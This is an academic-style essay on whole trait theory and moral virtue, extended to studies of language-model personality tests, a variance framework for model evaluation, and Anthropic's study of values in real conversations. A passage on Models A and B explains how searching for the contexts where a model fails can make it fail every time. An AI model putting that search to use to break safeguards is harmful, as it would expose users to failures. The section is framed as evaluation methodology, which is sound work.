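The character strengths study tested whether whole trait theory applies to valued traits. Its 199 German-speaking participants, three quarters of them students, first answered a questionnaire with ten items on each of 24 strengths, including honesty, kindness and bravery. Then, every day for two weeks, they rated how much they had shown each strength that day, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("all the time"). They completed 2,386 daily reports, about 12 each.

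For 18 of the 24 strengths, questionnaire scores correlated with average daily ratings at .30 or more, the researchers' threshold for saying that the theory fitted. They set it below the figures for the Big Five because each daily rating used a single item. Fairness, bravery, forgiveness, teamwork, leadership and self-regulation fell below it. Most of these depend on the situation. For example, people can't forgive on a day when no one has wronged them. Strengths that depend more on the situation also varied more from day to day.

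Honesty varied less within people than strengths did on average. But people who scored high on honesty varied slightly more across the strengths as a whole, so there is no sign that honest people behave more uniformly.

The study compared daily ratings with a questionnaire and did not compare one week with the next, so the evidence for stability comes from the other research. Its scale is also poor at detecting fraud, partly because participants rate their own honesty. A participant who spent the day alone and one who lied all day could both answer "not at all". Someone who was candid for eight hours and then forged a signature could truthfully answer "very frequently".

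### Doris's objection to averages

The philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman argued around the turn of the century that most people lack the traditional virtues, because small changes in a situation have large effects on moral behaviour. Christian Miller's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) describes one of their main examples, a 1969 experiment in which participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. 70 percent of those who were alone helped, compared with only 7 percent of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. Doris and Harman thought a compassionate person's willingness to help would not depend so heavily on what a stranger did.

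People may behave better outside the laboratory. Miller also cites a 2019 analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of street aggression, in which at least one bystander intervened in 91 percent of cases. But on average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most still did nothing.

The obvious defence is Epstein's argument that a single act is a poor sample of behaviour, which is consistent when averaged over many acts. Doris addressed this defence in his 2002 book, *Lack of Character*. He granted that nobody judges a pupil's mathematics by one question, and that the same might seem to apply to character. But he argued that people care far more about some acts than others. For example, knowing a partner's average loyalty is little help in predicting what they will do when seriously tempted.

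As Fleeson and Jayawickreme restate the objection, heinous acts are incompatible with virtue, and people with high averages might commit them, so a high average doesn't make someone virtuous.

### The simulated reply

Fleeson and Jayawickreme accept the first premise but dispute the second. They simulated 10,000 people with different levels of compassion and 25,000 acts for each person. A person's level of compassion correlated at only .20 with any single act, so situations and other influences accounted for 96 percent of the variance in acts. They counted the worst 21 of the 250 million acts as heinous.

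The third column of the table gives the number of heinous acts each group would have committed if average compassion had made no difference.

| Group, by average compassion | Share of people | Expected if the average made no difference | Heinous acts in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally exceptional | 2% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Virtuous | 13% | 2.7 | 0 |
| Morally good | 35% | 7.4 | 3 |
| Morally indifferent | 50% | 10.5 | 18 |

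The exceptional group's clean record is weak evidence, because a group that small would have no heinous acts about two times in three by luck alone. But the table as a whole supports the reply. A correlation that barely helps to predict an ordinary act makes a large difference to the odds of an extreme one. Under the simulation's assumptions, someone of average compassion has about a one in 1,000 chance of committing a heinous act in 25,000 tries, and someone two standard deviations above average has about a one in 10,000 chance.

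In *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, Romero (2025) makes the related point, against Doris's more recent work, that labels such as "small" obscure how much a statistical effect matters in practice.

The protection is weaker for less extreme acts, which Fleeson and Jayawickreme call "outrageous". Nineteen of the 1,307 virtuous people (1.5 percent) committed one, as did 105 of the 3,531 morally good people (3 percent). Fleeson and Jayawickreme acknowledge that a high average is no guarantee against such acts.

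A more serious difficulty is that the simulation gives everyone the same spread. The acts of someone two standard deviations above average in compassion have a mean of 0.4 (0.20 times 2) and a standard deviation of 0.98. The line for heinous acts is at −5.26, which is 5.8 standard deviations below that mean. If the same person's acts had a standard deviation of 1.3, the line would be only 4.4 standard deviations away, and the chance of crossing it at least once in 25,000 acts would rise from about one in 10,000 to about 15 percent. This very compassionate but changeable person would be far more likely to commit a heinous act than a steady person of average compassion. Fleeson's own studies found that people differ in spread, and these differences are important in whole trait theory, but the simulation leaves them out.

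The bell shape matters too. Fleeson and Jayawickreme defend it by arguing that worse acts are rarer, with murder less common than assault and assault less common than dirty looks. But many distributions thin out towards the bottom, and some thin out much more slowly than the normal curve.

They also argue that the simulation overstates the danger, because real people respond to situations in patterns, not at random. But a pattern can increase the danger as well as reduce it. If Karin falsifies accounts whenever her firm is about to fail, she behaves more predictably than anyone in the simulation, and she is certain to commit fraud once the firm is in that position.

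### Right reasons and forbidden acts

Aristotle required more of a good person than a low probability of acting badly. In the chapter *Character and Consistency*, Doris quotes his claim that the good person "will never" do hateful and mean acts, and the philosopher John McDowell's view that genuine virtue should "produce nothing but right conduct". A normal distribution has no lower limit, so each of the 10,000 simulated people, however compassionate, has some chance of committing murder, and none of them is virtuous by Aristotle's standard.

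His defenders can respond to this by saying that virtue is rare. Miller notes that Plato and Aristotle both believed this long before there were experiments on the question.

McDowell's account also explains why a virtuous person would never do certain things. Suppose two officials each refuse a bribe. One weighs the money against the risk of prison and decides the risk is too great. The other doesn't count the money as a reason to accept; in McDowell's term, virtue has "silenced" it. Their records are identical so far, but a larger or safer bribe could change the first official's mind.

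Fowers, Cokelet and Leonhardt (2024) similarly define moral virtues as acquired traits that people show in behaviour, guide by knowledge and are fully motivated to exercise. Knowledge matters because the same outward act can be virtuous or foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives the example of courage, which involves recognising when it is reasonable to stand one's ground in battle and when it isn't. A researcher who only counted how often soldiers stood firm would score the reckless ones highest.

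Miller regards character traits as a kind of personality trait, but he objects to how personality psychology would assess them. On that approach, according to Miller (2023), there are only virtues and vices, and one person can have both compassion and the opposing vice of cruelty at the same time. He prefers to add a third category of mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices. Karin's disposition to tell the truth could be a mixed trait. She would then have neither the virtue of honesty nor the vice of dishonesty, which describes her better than saying she has a lot of one and a little of the other.

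The explanatory part of whole trait theory consists of goals and beliefs, so the theory can include a person's reasons, but it can't distinguish good reasons from bad ones. An accountant who tells the truth from fear of an audit and one who thinks that clients deserve the truth both have a whole trait. Fowers and colleagues object that Jayawickreme and Fleeson don't account for the moral side of virtue or for practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. They conclude that personality traits and virtues are two kinds of trait. In *Virtue Measurement*, Snow, Wright and Warren (2019) instead try to combine whole trait theory with a broadly Aristotelian account. Either way, the standard for good reasons has to come from ethics, because a record of states doesn't contain one.

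### Average, spread and worst act

Even if we set reasons aside, calling someone honest could mean that their average honesty is high, that it varies little, or that it never falls below a certain level. Suppose we rate three people on 100 occasions when each could have lied. A 7 is complete candour, a 4 is shading the truth, a 3 is a deliberate lie that does little harm, and a 1 is a grave fraud.

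| | Karin | Luis | Marta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Ninety-nine 7s, one 1 | One hundred 4s | Eighty 7s, twenty 3s |
| Mean | 6.94 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Standard deviation | 0.60 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Worst act | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Suppose honesty requires a mean of at least 6, a standard deviation of at most 1 and no act below 3. Karin, Luis and Marta each meet two of these requirements and fail the third. Karin has an act below 3, Luis's mean is below 6 and Marta's standard deviation is above 1. Meeting any two of the requirements therefore doesn't guarantee meeting the third.

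Karin's standard deviation is the largest possible for someone with her mean, yet it is small enough to look reassuring. A longer record would make the fraud even harder to see. With 999 truthful occasions and one fraud, her mean would be 6.99 and her standard deviation 0.19, but her victims would have lost just as much.

A small spread is the least convincing of these standards for virtue. Luis is perfectly steady, but nobody would call him honest. A standard deviation also treats good and bad extremes alike, so giving a kidney to a stranger could increase the measured spread of someone's compassion as much as an act of cruelty would. Spread matters mainly because, for a given average and shape, a wider distribution makes very bad acts more likely.

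How much the average and the worst act each matter depends on the virtue and on why somebody is asking. Doris suggests that loyalty may require unfailing commitment, while compassion may require helping on only a certain share of occasions. A colleague who wants to know whether to believe Karin about a train time can rely on her average, but a client about to hand her a pension fund has more reason to care about the worst thing she might do.

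Some occasions are also better evidence of character than others. Doris calls a situation diagnostic if it discourages a behaviour so strongly that, when someone does it anyway, their character explains it better than the situation does. A situation where a lie would gain nothing isn't diagnostic of honesty. If only five of Karin's 100 occasions gave her a strong reason to lie, then she committed fraud on one of those five, and most of her excellent average came from occasions that hardly tested her. The same doubt applies to people with clean records. Luis has never done anything worse than shade the truth, but perhaps only because nobody has offered him enough money.

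## Personality tests of language models across runs and settings

Researchers can run a language model as often as they like, and several groups have given models personality tests many times. Some repeated one questionnaire in an unchanged context, which measures sampling variation. Others described a new situation or started a different kind of conversation, and recorded how much the model's apparent personality changed.

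### A hundred runs of the same questionnaire

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave four language models a Chinese version of the BFI-2, a Big Five questionnaire with 12 items for each trait. Each item is scored from 1 to 5, so trait totals range from 12 to 60. Each model completed the questionnaire 100 times with no memory of earlier runs, answering each item with only an option number. For comparison, 60 young adults completed it twice, two weeks apart.

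The large models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model listed as "V3/R1", a label that combines the names of two related systems. The small ones were ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3.1-8B, which have about six and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), while DeepSeek's has 671 billion. Newer models have superseded all four. The table gives the variance of each model's totals over its 100 runs.

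| Trait | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | ChatGLM3-6B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 5.1 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| Agreeableness | 2.2 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Neuroticism | 2.3 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| Openness | 3.6 | 3.8 | 5.3 | 8.4 |

GPT-4o's conscientiousness total had a variance of 1.4, so it typically moved by little more than one point between runs. Llama's neuroticism total typically moved by about 3.4 points. If a model answered at random, each answer would have a variance of 2 and the total of 12 answers would have a variance of 24, so the variance of Llama's neuroticism total was about half that of random answering.

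A small variance doesn't show that a model has a trait. GPT-4o and DeepSeek averaged 55 to 58 for agreeableness and conscientiousness and about 18 for neuroticism, a flattering and distinctive profile. The two small models averaged between 34 and 42 on every trait, close to the midpoint of 36. Random answers would produce that average. If half the items are reversed ones such as "I am a person who lacks imagination", choosing option 4 every time would produce it too, with a variance of zero, even though the answers wouldn't depend on the questions.

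Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much less stable than people, whose individual variance they describe as close to zero. But they measured stability differently for models and people. For people they calculated the correlation between the two sessions, which was .76 to .90 depending on the trait, and correlations of that size are compatible with considerable change. If people's extraversion totals had a standard deviation of 7, the observed correlation of .89 would imply a variance of about 5.4 within each person ((1 − .89) × 49), slightly more than GPT-4o's.

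Based on the published means and variances, the totals from one run of each model should correlate with those from another run at about .76 for extraversion and .87 to .96 for the other traits, which is about as high as the correlations for people. There are only four models, and they differ so much from each other that their relative positions easily stay the same between runs. Still, the data don't show that a model's answers to a repeated questionnaire are less stable than a person's.

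### The same questions in other words

Wang and colleagues also reworded the questionnaire in three ways. One version asked how similar the respondent was to a person with a certain characteristic, another asked how accurately a description fit the respondent, and the last asked how often it applied, from "never" to "always". The next table shows the variances averaged across the five traits.

| Model | Original wording | Similarity | Accuracy | Frequency |
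|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 6.4 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 9.8 | 12.2 | 13.4 | 10.8 |

The researchers infer that larger models have more stable personalities. Results with the original wording support this, but the smallest model, ChatGLM3-6B, varied least on the similarity and frequency versions. Only Llama consistently varied more than the large models, and one model isn't enough to establish an effect of size.

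Wording often affected scores more than chance did. GPT-4o's average for conscientiousness was 55.1 on the original questionnaire and 52.4, 57.4 and 48.7 on the three rewordings. Across all 400 runs, wording accounts for about 77 percent of the variance, and differences between runs of the same version account for the rest. Some of the wording effect may be reasonable, since a person could strongly agree that she is reliable and still say she is reliable "often" rather than "always".

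The variance of GPT-4o's conscientiousness totals also changed, from 1.4 with the original wording to 5.5 with the similarity wording. Chance typically shifts a variance based on 100 runs by about 14 percent, too little to explain a fourfold difference, so a figure for GPT-4o's spread applies only to the wording that produced it. Fleeson's students kept much the same spread from one week to the next, but they answered the same items each time.

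Some of the scores reflect a model's failure to give valid answers rather than its personality. ChatGLM3-6B refused to answer some items, which lowered its totals on the accuracy version. Its average extraversion score fell from 37.9 to 30.8, although refusing to answer is not a sign of introversion. On a second questionnaire, which offered only options A and B, Llama sometimes chose C.

### Defining a model's personality as a distribution

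Based on these results, Wang and colleagues propose an "Ecological Distribution-based Personality Definition", in which a model's personality is the statistical distribution of its output over many runs. They add that this distribution depends on context and differs between models. They credit earlier researchers with the idea of treating a model's personality as a probability distribution.

The proposal resembles Fleeson's account of traits, but the data differ. Fleeson recorded students' states at different hours of their lives, while Wang and colleagues collected repeated answers to general questions about what the respondent is like. The human equivalent would be to have Anna fill in one questionnaire a hundred times, forgetting it after each attempt. Her scores would show how consistently she describes herself, but not how she acts at parties or in seminars. The definition mentions context,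 but repeating a questionnaire samples only one context.

Wang and colleagues also say that the results follow a normal distribution. They illustrate this with a bell curve for ChatGLM3-6B's extraversion, which they drew by entering the mean and standard deviation into a spreadsheet function. That function produces a bell curve for any data, so the curve isn't evidence that the scores are normally distributed. DeepSeek's agreeableness scores on the similarity version can't be. They averaged 59.1 with a standard deviation of 1.08, and a normal distribution with those values would put about a fifth of the scores above 60, the highest possible score.

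The source of the variation is also unclear. The researchers fixed the random seed, the number from which a sampling procedure generates its random choices. A model given the same context and seed should normally give the same answers, but the totals varied, so either the seed didn't control the sampling or something else differed between runs.

### Imagined places and life events

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PTCBENCH*, tested how a model's answers change with its situation, which can't be learned from repeated runs. They used the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, another Big Five questionnaire with totals of up to 60, and collected 39,240 records of trait scores. Some records came from a neutral context, and others from contexts that described one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or one of six life events, such as marriage or losing a job.

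The study tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b. It also tested two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, both running on GPT-4o-mini. Agent frameworks are programs that give a language model extra instructions and steps so that it can carry out tasks. An appendix gives a different list, which includes GPT-4o and Claude 2.0, so the versions tested are uncertain. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer generations of models.

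In the neutral context, repeated scores barely differed. Gemini, Claude and AutoGen scored about 46 to 50 for openness and conscientiousness and 28 to 33 for neuroticism. GPT-4o-mini scored lower on most traits, with about 44 for agreeableness and conscientiousness. But the method made stable scores likely. Yu and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2, which reduces sampling variation. They also discarded and reran trials in which the repeated scores didn't agree well enough, which would make any respondent look consistent.

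Descriptions of places and events moved the scores much further. The table gives the largest changes that Yu and colleagues describe for each system.

| System | Places | Life events |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Openness and extraversion up by as much as 10 | Extraversion up by as much as 9.3 with a new relationship or marriage |
| GPT-4o-mini | Neuroticism up by as much as 5 | Neuroticism up by 11.6 after divorce |
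| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up by more than 7 in a bar | Neuroticism up by more than 14 after divorce or job loss |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Neuroticism up by as much as 5 | Neuroticism up by as much as 17.9 |
| CAMEL | Conscientiousness and extraversion down by 4 to 6 | Similar, but milder than AutoGen |
| AutoGen | Conscientiousness down by nearly 20 | Conscientiousness down by 16 to 18 after graduation or job loss |

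With 12 items per trait, a 20-point fall means the average answer moved by about 1.7 points on a five-point scale. AutoGen and CAMEL used the same underlying model, so the difference between them probably comes from how each framework instructs the model.

AutoGen's answers changed greatly with the context but hardly at all between runs in the same context. The reliability of a single run, where 1 is perfect, was .93 in the neutral context and .91 in the described situations, compared with .67 and .64 for GPT-4o-mini on its own. Yu and colleagues call AutoGen's behaviour unstable, but someone who knew the context could have predicted its answers more accurately than GPT-4o-mini's.

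The instructions may have caused much of the change. They included the model's earlier scores, a direction to immerse itself fully in the situation, and the statement that "both the place and the event might subtly influence your thoughts and reactions". A model that follows instructions will answer as a recently divorced person might, just as Fleeson's students became boisterous when he told them to act extraverted. The test therefore shows how far an instruction can move the answers, but not that a model helping a user through a divorce would itself become more neurotic.

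Yu and colleagues' comparison of models with people is unreliable. They write that life events often change models' scores at least ten times as much as they change people's. But every effect they list for Claude Sonnet 4 is, apart from rounding, the human figure multiplied by a constant for each trait: 1.3 for openness and agreeableness, 1.4 for conscientiousness, and 1.5 for extraversion and neuroticism. The figures for GPT-OSS-120b follow the same pattern with other constants. Separate measurements of a model wouldn't produce this pattern, so the figures can't count as evidence about either model. The table also contradicts the text, since Claude's neuroticism after a divorce falls slightly in the table but rises by more than 14 points in the text. Describing a situation to a model plausibly changes its answers, but somebody else needs to check by how much.

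In a further test, Yu and colleagues assigned GPT-4o-mini a personality before describing the situation. The model followed the instructions closely, averaging extraversion totals of 52.5, 34.9 and 20.9 when asked for high, medium and low levels. Describing a divorce then lowered neuroticism by 2.7 points in the high condition, but raised it by 3.6 in the medium condition and 6.2 in the low condition. Yu and colleagues suggest that a high preset level restrains change. The limits of the scale may explain some of this, since neuroticism started at 13.5 in the low condition, where it could hardly fall, and at 55.1 in the high condition, where it couldn't rise much.

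### The same personality in different conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, looked at conversations instead of questionnaires. They instructed a model to be high or low on one Big Five trait, for example "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic", and had it talk to a second model with no personality instruction. They used the same instructions in four settings:

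- an exchange of friendly personal questions
- a dispute in which the model was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed
- a joint decision about which of five artworks to save from a fire
- a reply to someone in distress, such as a person who had failed an exam again

Han and colleagues used a program called LIWC to count words in various categories, and a trained classifier to estimate the speaker's traits. They also prompted a language model to rate each conversation as an expert psychologist. In the two tasks that needed an agreement, they recorded whether the models reached one and how much the instructed model conceded.

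The psychologist model's ratings mostly matched the instructions. The gap between high and low versions of a trait was widest in the friendly exchange and the fire scenario, and narrower in the dispute and the reply to someone in distress. The models' behaviour also differed by trait. Agreeable buyers gave up more than 40 percent of their refund by the end, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10 percent. In the fire scenario, where the two models began with opposite rankings, agreeable and open models moved 6 or 7 points from their starting order, about half of the 12 points needed to adopt the other model's order completely.

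Han and colleagues interpret these results through whole trait theory. They read the differences between conversations as coherent adaptation to different goals rather than inconsistency, but leave open whether the changes serve a function for models as they do for people.

The word counts give this reading little support. Agreeable models used positive emotion words at a rate of 10.3 or 10.4 percent in all four settings, and disagreeable models at 4.6 or 4.7 percent. These rates should differ more between a dispute over a refund and small talk. The clearest differences between settings come from the psychologist model. Han and colleagues told this model about the setting, so it may have judged the same remark by different standards in a dispute and in a friendly chat.

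The evidence on agreements is weak. Han and colleagues don't report the model version or the number of dialogues, but every agreement rate is a multiple of 10 percent, which suggests ten dialogues in each condition. In the fire scenario, agreeable models reached agreement 90 percent of the time and disagreeable ones 70 percent. If those rates represent nine and seven out of ten dialogues, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large more than half the time. The neuroticism results are even harder to interpret, because models labelled high in neuroticism used fewer negative emotion words than those labelled low. The labels may be reversed.

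Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, used a larger design that separates the effect of an instruction from that of a role. They generated 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese with GPT-5.2, the newest model in any of these studies, though no longer OpenAI's flagship. The model played a chat partner, or a salesperson or customer in an electronics shop. In some dialogues, the researchers also instructed it to be high on one trait. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated how strongly GPT-5.2 expressed each trait.

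The table shows roughly what share of the variance in those ratings came from each source in English dialogues with no style instructions.

| Trait | Personality instruction | Role | Combination of the two | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 25% | 42% | 12% | 20% |
| Conscientiousness | 13% | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Extraversion | 29% | 25% | 0% | 46% |
| Agreeableness | 5% | 8% | 2% | 85% |

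For openness, the role of salesperson or customer mattered more than an instruction to be open. For neuroticism, the instruction accounted for 93 percent. The last column covers differences among dialogues with the same instruction and role, so it includes both sampling variation and inconsistent rating. Inconsistent rating probably explains a large part of these differences for agreeableness, because a second judging model's ratings correlated with Gemini's at only .50, compared with .90 for neuroticism.

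These shares depend on the roles that Nagao and colleagues chose. Roles such as prison guard or nurse could have changed agreeableness much more.

Nagao and colleagues also ran dialogues with no personality instruction, which are the closest of these tests to a model's default behaviour. GPT-5.2 came across as more conscientious in the shop and more open in casual chat. Whole trait theory predicts this pattern for a person whose goals differ between the two settings. But an average for each role doesn't show whether the model has a personality that persists across roles, because any capable speaker would sound more businesslike when selling a television.

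### Different users, similar answers

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, found much less sensitivity to context, though they were studying how models respond to different users. Their Chameleon dataset contains 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, three from each, written in different forums. For each post, GPT-4o filled in questionnaires as if it were the author, using features other software had extracted from the text. Across 26 measures of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk, differences between posts by the same user accounted for 72 to 74 percent of the variance.

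The figure resembles those from experience sampling, but it is less informative. Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, acknowledge that it was calculated without removing measurement noise, which could be considerable. Harry and colleagues extracted the features in two ways, and the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at only .06 on average. Some of the variation must be real, since posts in a forum about suicide scored higher on neuroticism and posts about personal finance scored higher on security. But we can't tell how much of the 72 to 74 percent comes from changes in the users and how much from errors in scoring their posts.

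Harry and colleagues then sorted the posts into six psychological profiles, such as a distressed and vulnerable user or a driven and assertive one. They put 127 questions to GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, each with one of the six profiles or with none. Adding a profile changed the answers somewhat, but the choice of profile made little difference. On a measure of similarity in meaning with a maximum of 1, answers to the same question averaged .77 for Llama, .82 for GPT-4o and .85 for Qwen. The researchers call the models "state-blind" because an anxious user and a confident one would receive much the same reply.

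Whether .82 is high depends on how similar two answers to an identical prompt would be. GPT-4o adapted noticeably to the profile if those answers would score .95, but hardly adapted if they would also score about .82. Answers to the same question share a subject, which raises their similarity even when the tone differs. The models received a description of the user, and a panicked message from a real person might have changed the reply more than the label "distressed" did.

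The finding doesn't contradict the large shifts in the other studies. Yu and colleagues told the model that it was itself going through a divorce, and Nagao and colleagues told it to be a salesperson. Harry and colleagues only told it whom it was talking to. A model could readily take on a new role and still treat all its users alike. Treating them alike might even indicate a steady disposition, as with a doctor who is equally calm with every patient. So Harry and colleagues measured how well models adapt to users, which is separate from how variable the models' own traits are.

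In their last experiment, Harry and colleagues gave identical answers to three reward models, which score responses for use in training. When they described the user as distressed, one reward model raised its scores and the other two lowered them. The description of a context can therefore change a model's rating of the same text, which is a reason to distrust ratings like those in Han and colleagues' study, where the judge knew the setting.

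### From answers to conduct

Wang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues measured little besides which option a model chose. GPT-4o scored 55 out of 60 for conscientiousness because it agreed with statements about being organised and reliable. The score doesn't show whether the model checks its calculations or admits that it skipped a step. Fleeson and Gallagher measured how well questionnaires predict people's average daily behaviour. Neither study measured this for models, so we don't know how much a ten-point change in a questionnaire score would matter to a user.

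Yu and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with performance by giving GPT-OSS-120b reasoning problems in the situations that had changed its scores most. They report that accuracy rose in situations that had raised openness scores and fell in those that had raised neuroticism scores. But in summarizing the finding, they write that stressful situations such as divorce tend to improve reasoning, which is the opposite of what they describe in detail. Even a consistent result would have more than one possible explanation, because a paragraph about a divorce could distract the model from a logic problem and also change its questionnaire answers, without either effect causing the other.

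The refund dispute comes closer to measuring behaviour, since making a concession is an action. However, Han and colleagues had told the models to be kind or hostile, so their results show that a model can act out a description, but not how it bargains without an assigned personality. Instructed and default personalities may also respond differently to a situation. In Yu and colleagues' tests, a divorce raised GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism by 11.6 points when it had no personality instruction, but by only 3.6 when it was told to be moderately neurotic.

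A personality that a model is instructed to adopt may also be too uniform to represent a human one. Harry and Feng compared simulated people, each based on a fixed written description, with the real users in the Reddit data. The simulated people behaved almost the same in every situation, while the real users varied far more. None of the systems they tested reproduced the reactions that distinguish one person from another, such as those of Mischel's two men.

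Wang and colleagues also did not test whether the spread or skew of a model's answers is stable, as Fleeson did for his students. They could do so by applying the split-half method to the runs they already have. Chance would typically shift the skew by about 0.35 with 50 runs in each half, and by about 0.08 with 1,000. They could then repeat the comparison with a different wording or role.

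## Describing a model by its behaviour over contexts and samples

The personality tests mostly examined the effect of either chance or context alone, but predicting how a model will behave in use requires describing both.

One way to describe a model's behaviour is to imagine two draws. The first picks a context from a context distribution, meaning the contexts a claim covers and how often each occurs. The second picks one of the responses the model could give in that context. A researcher scores the response, for example from 1 to 7 for candour. After many pairs of draws, the scores form a density distribution like Anna's. If the researcher instead scores each response 1 when a specified unwanted behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the mean score is the failure rate.

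### Variance from contexts and from sampling

The law of total variance divides the spread of the scores between the two draws. If *C* is the context and *Y* is the score, then

Var(*Y*) = Var(E[*Y* | *C*]) + E[Var(*Y* | *C*)]

E[*Y* | *C*] is the model's average score over many runs in one context, so Var(E[*Y* | *C*]) measures how much these averages differ from context to context. Var(*Y* | *C*) is the variance among runs in one context, and its average over all contexts, E[Var(*Y* | *C*)], measures sampling variation.

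Suppose half of a model's users ask neutral questions and the other half state their own opinion first. The model's candour averages 6 with a variance of 0.5 when the question is neutral, and 4 with a variance of 1.5 when the user has given an opinion. The variance between the two averages is 1, and the average variance within a context is also 1, so context and chance each contribute half of the total variance of 2. If all users asked neutral questions, the total would fall to 0.5.

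Harry and Feng apply the same law twice to a population of people, which adds a term for differences between people. The variation left after accounting for people and situations is noise. A study of several models would also need the extra term. But in studies of people, the noise includes the effects of any details of the situation that the researchers didn't record. Rerunning a model in the same context separates those effects from random variation.

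That takes at least two runs in each context. Averages from only a few runs will also be slightly wrong, which makes contexts look more different than they are. In the candour example, averages of ten runs would have a variance of about 1.1 instead of 1, because a tenth of the sampling variance remains. The researcher can estimate this excess and subtract it.

The two variances don't identify the contexts in which the model behaves badly. Like Mischel's two men, two models could have the same mean and the same two variances but behave badly towards opposite kinds of people. A useful description therefore also has to include how the model behaves in particular kinds of context.

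### Two models that fail once in a thousand runs

Two hypothetical models, A and B, both fail once in 1,000 runs on average. Model A fails with probability 0.001 in every context, while Model B always fails in one context in 1,000 and never fails in the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Variance between contexts | 0 | 0.000999 |
| Variance within contexts | 0.000999 | 0 |
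| Chance of at least one failure in 100 runs of one random context | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| The same, in the model's worst context | 9.5% | 100% |

A and B have the same total variance, 0.001 × 0.999, but all of A's comes from sampling and all of B's comes from context.

If a tester draws a new context for every run, they cannot tell A from B, however many runs they do, because each run has a 0.001 chance of failure in either case. They can distinguish them by doing ten runs in each of 1,000 contexts. A will fail about ten times, nearly always in ten different contexts. B will fail all ten times in any of its bad contexts that the test includes.

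That "if" matters because 1,000 randomly drawn contexts have a 37 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of including none of B's bad ones, and B would then pass every run. A would pass all 10,000 runs in only about one of every 22,000 tests.

Trying 10,000 contexts once each, then rerunning the ones that produced a failure, would be a better use of 10,000 runs. The chance of missing all of B's bad contexts would fall from 37 percent to about one in 22,000. Nine reruns of a failed context would then distinguish the two models, since B would fail all nine and A would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing even once more. Real models presumably lie between these extremes, and a single run will usually miss a context that makes a model fail one time in ten.

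Someone who tries one randomly chosen context 100 times has a 9.5 percent chance of getting at least one failure from A (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), but only a 0.1 percent chance with B, because retrying a harmless context never makes B fail. If they can search for a context where B fails, they can make it fail every time once they find one. Searching doesn't help with A, because no context is worse than another, and they would need about 690 attempts for an even chance of at least one failure.

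The remedies differ as well. If a developer runs A three times and takes the majority answer, the failure rate drops from one in 1,000 to about three in a million. This doesn't help B, which gives the same wrong answer all three times in its bad contexts. Blocking those contexts would eliminate B's failures but wouldn't help A, which has no bad contexts. A developer who knows only the average failure rate can't tell which remedy to choose.

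### Values in real conversations

To describe a model in use this way, researchers need contexts from real users. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) is probably the nearest counterpart to experience sampling for a language model. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Most were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced.

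They wanted to know which values the model expresses. They counted as a value any consideration about what is good or right that seems to shape a response, such as "patient wellbeing" or "historical accuracy". Another prompted model first removed conversations that called mainly for facts, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the assistant had stated or shown in each one. For example, if a user complained about a badly matched job and the assistant suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

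The lists contained 3,307 different values, with an average of four per conversation. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 percent of conversations, "professionalism" in 22.9 percent and "transparency" in 17.4 percent. Three quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 percent of conversations.

The common values varied least from task to task, while many rarer ones depended heavily on what the user wanted. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually frequent in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. Huang and colleagues tested these links by comparing how often a value appeared in a task with how often it would have appeared if values and tasks were unrelated. They divided the difference by its standard error and counted results above 4.33 as significant. "Historical accuracy" scored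 24.55 in controversial history. A score that high rules out chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, because in a sample this big even a modest difference produces a high score.

The values Claude expressed also varied with the user's. When Claude's reply supported a value the user had expressed, Claude expressed that value too about 20 percent of the time, compared with only 1.2 percent in replies that strongly resisted the user. Users who valued "deception" mostly wanted harmful or explicit material, and Claude tended to respond with "ethical integrity" and "honesty".

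Some of the variation between tasks comes from the tasks themselves. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a prayer. "Religious devotion" shapes the text, but it is unclear whether the value belongs to the model or to the request. Ella's talkativeness when selling telephones raised the same problem.

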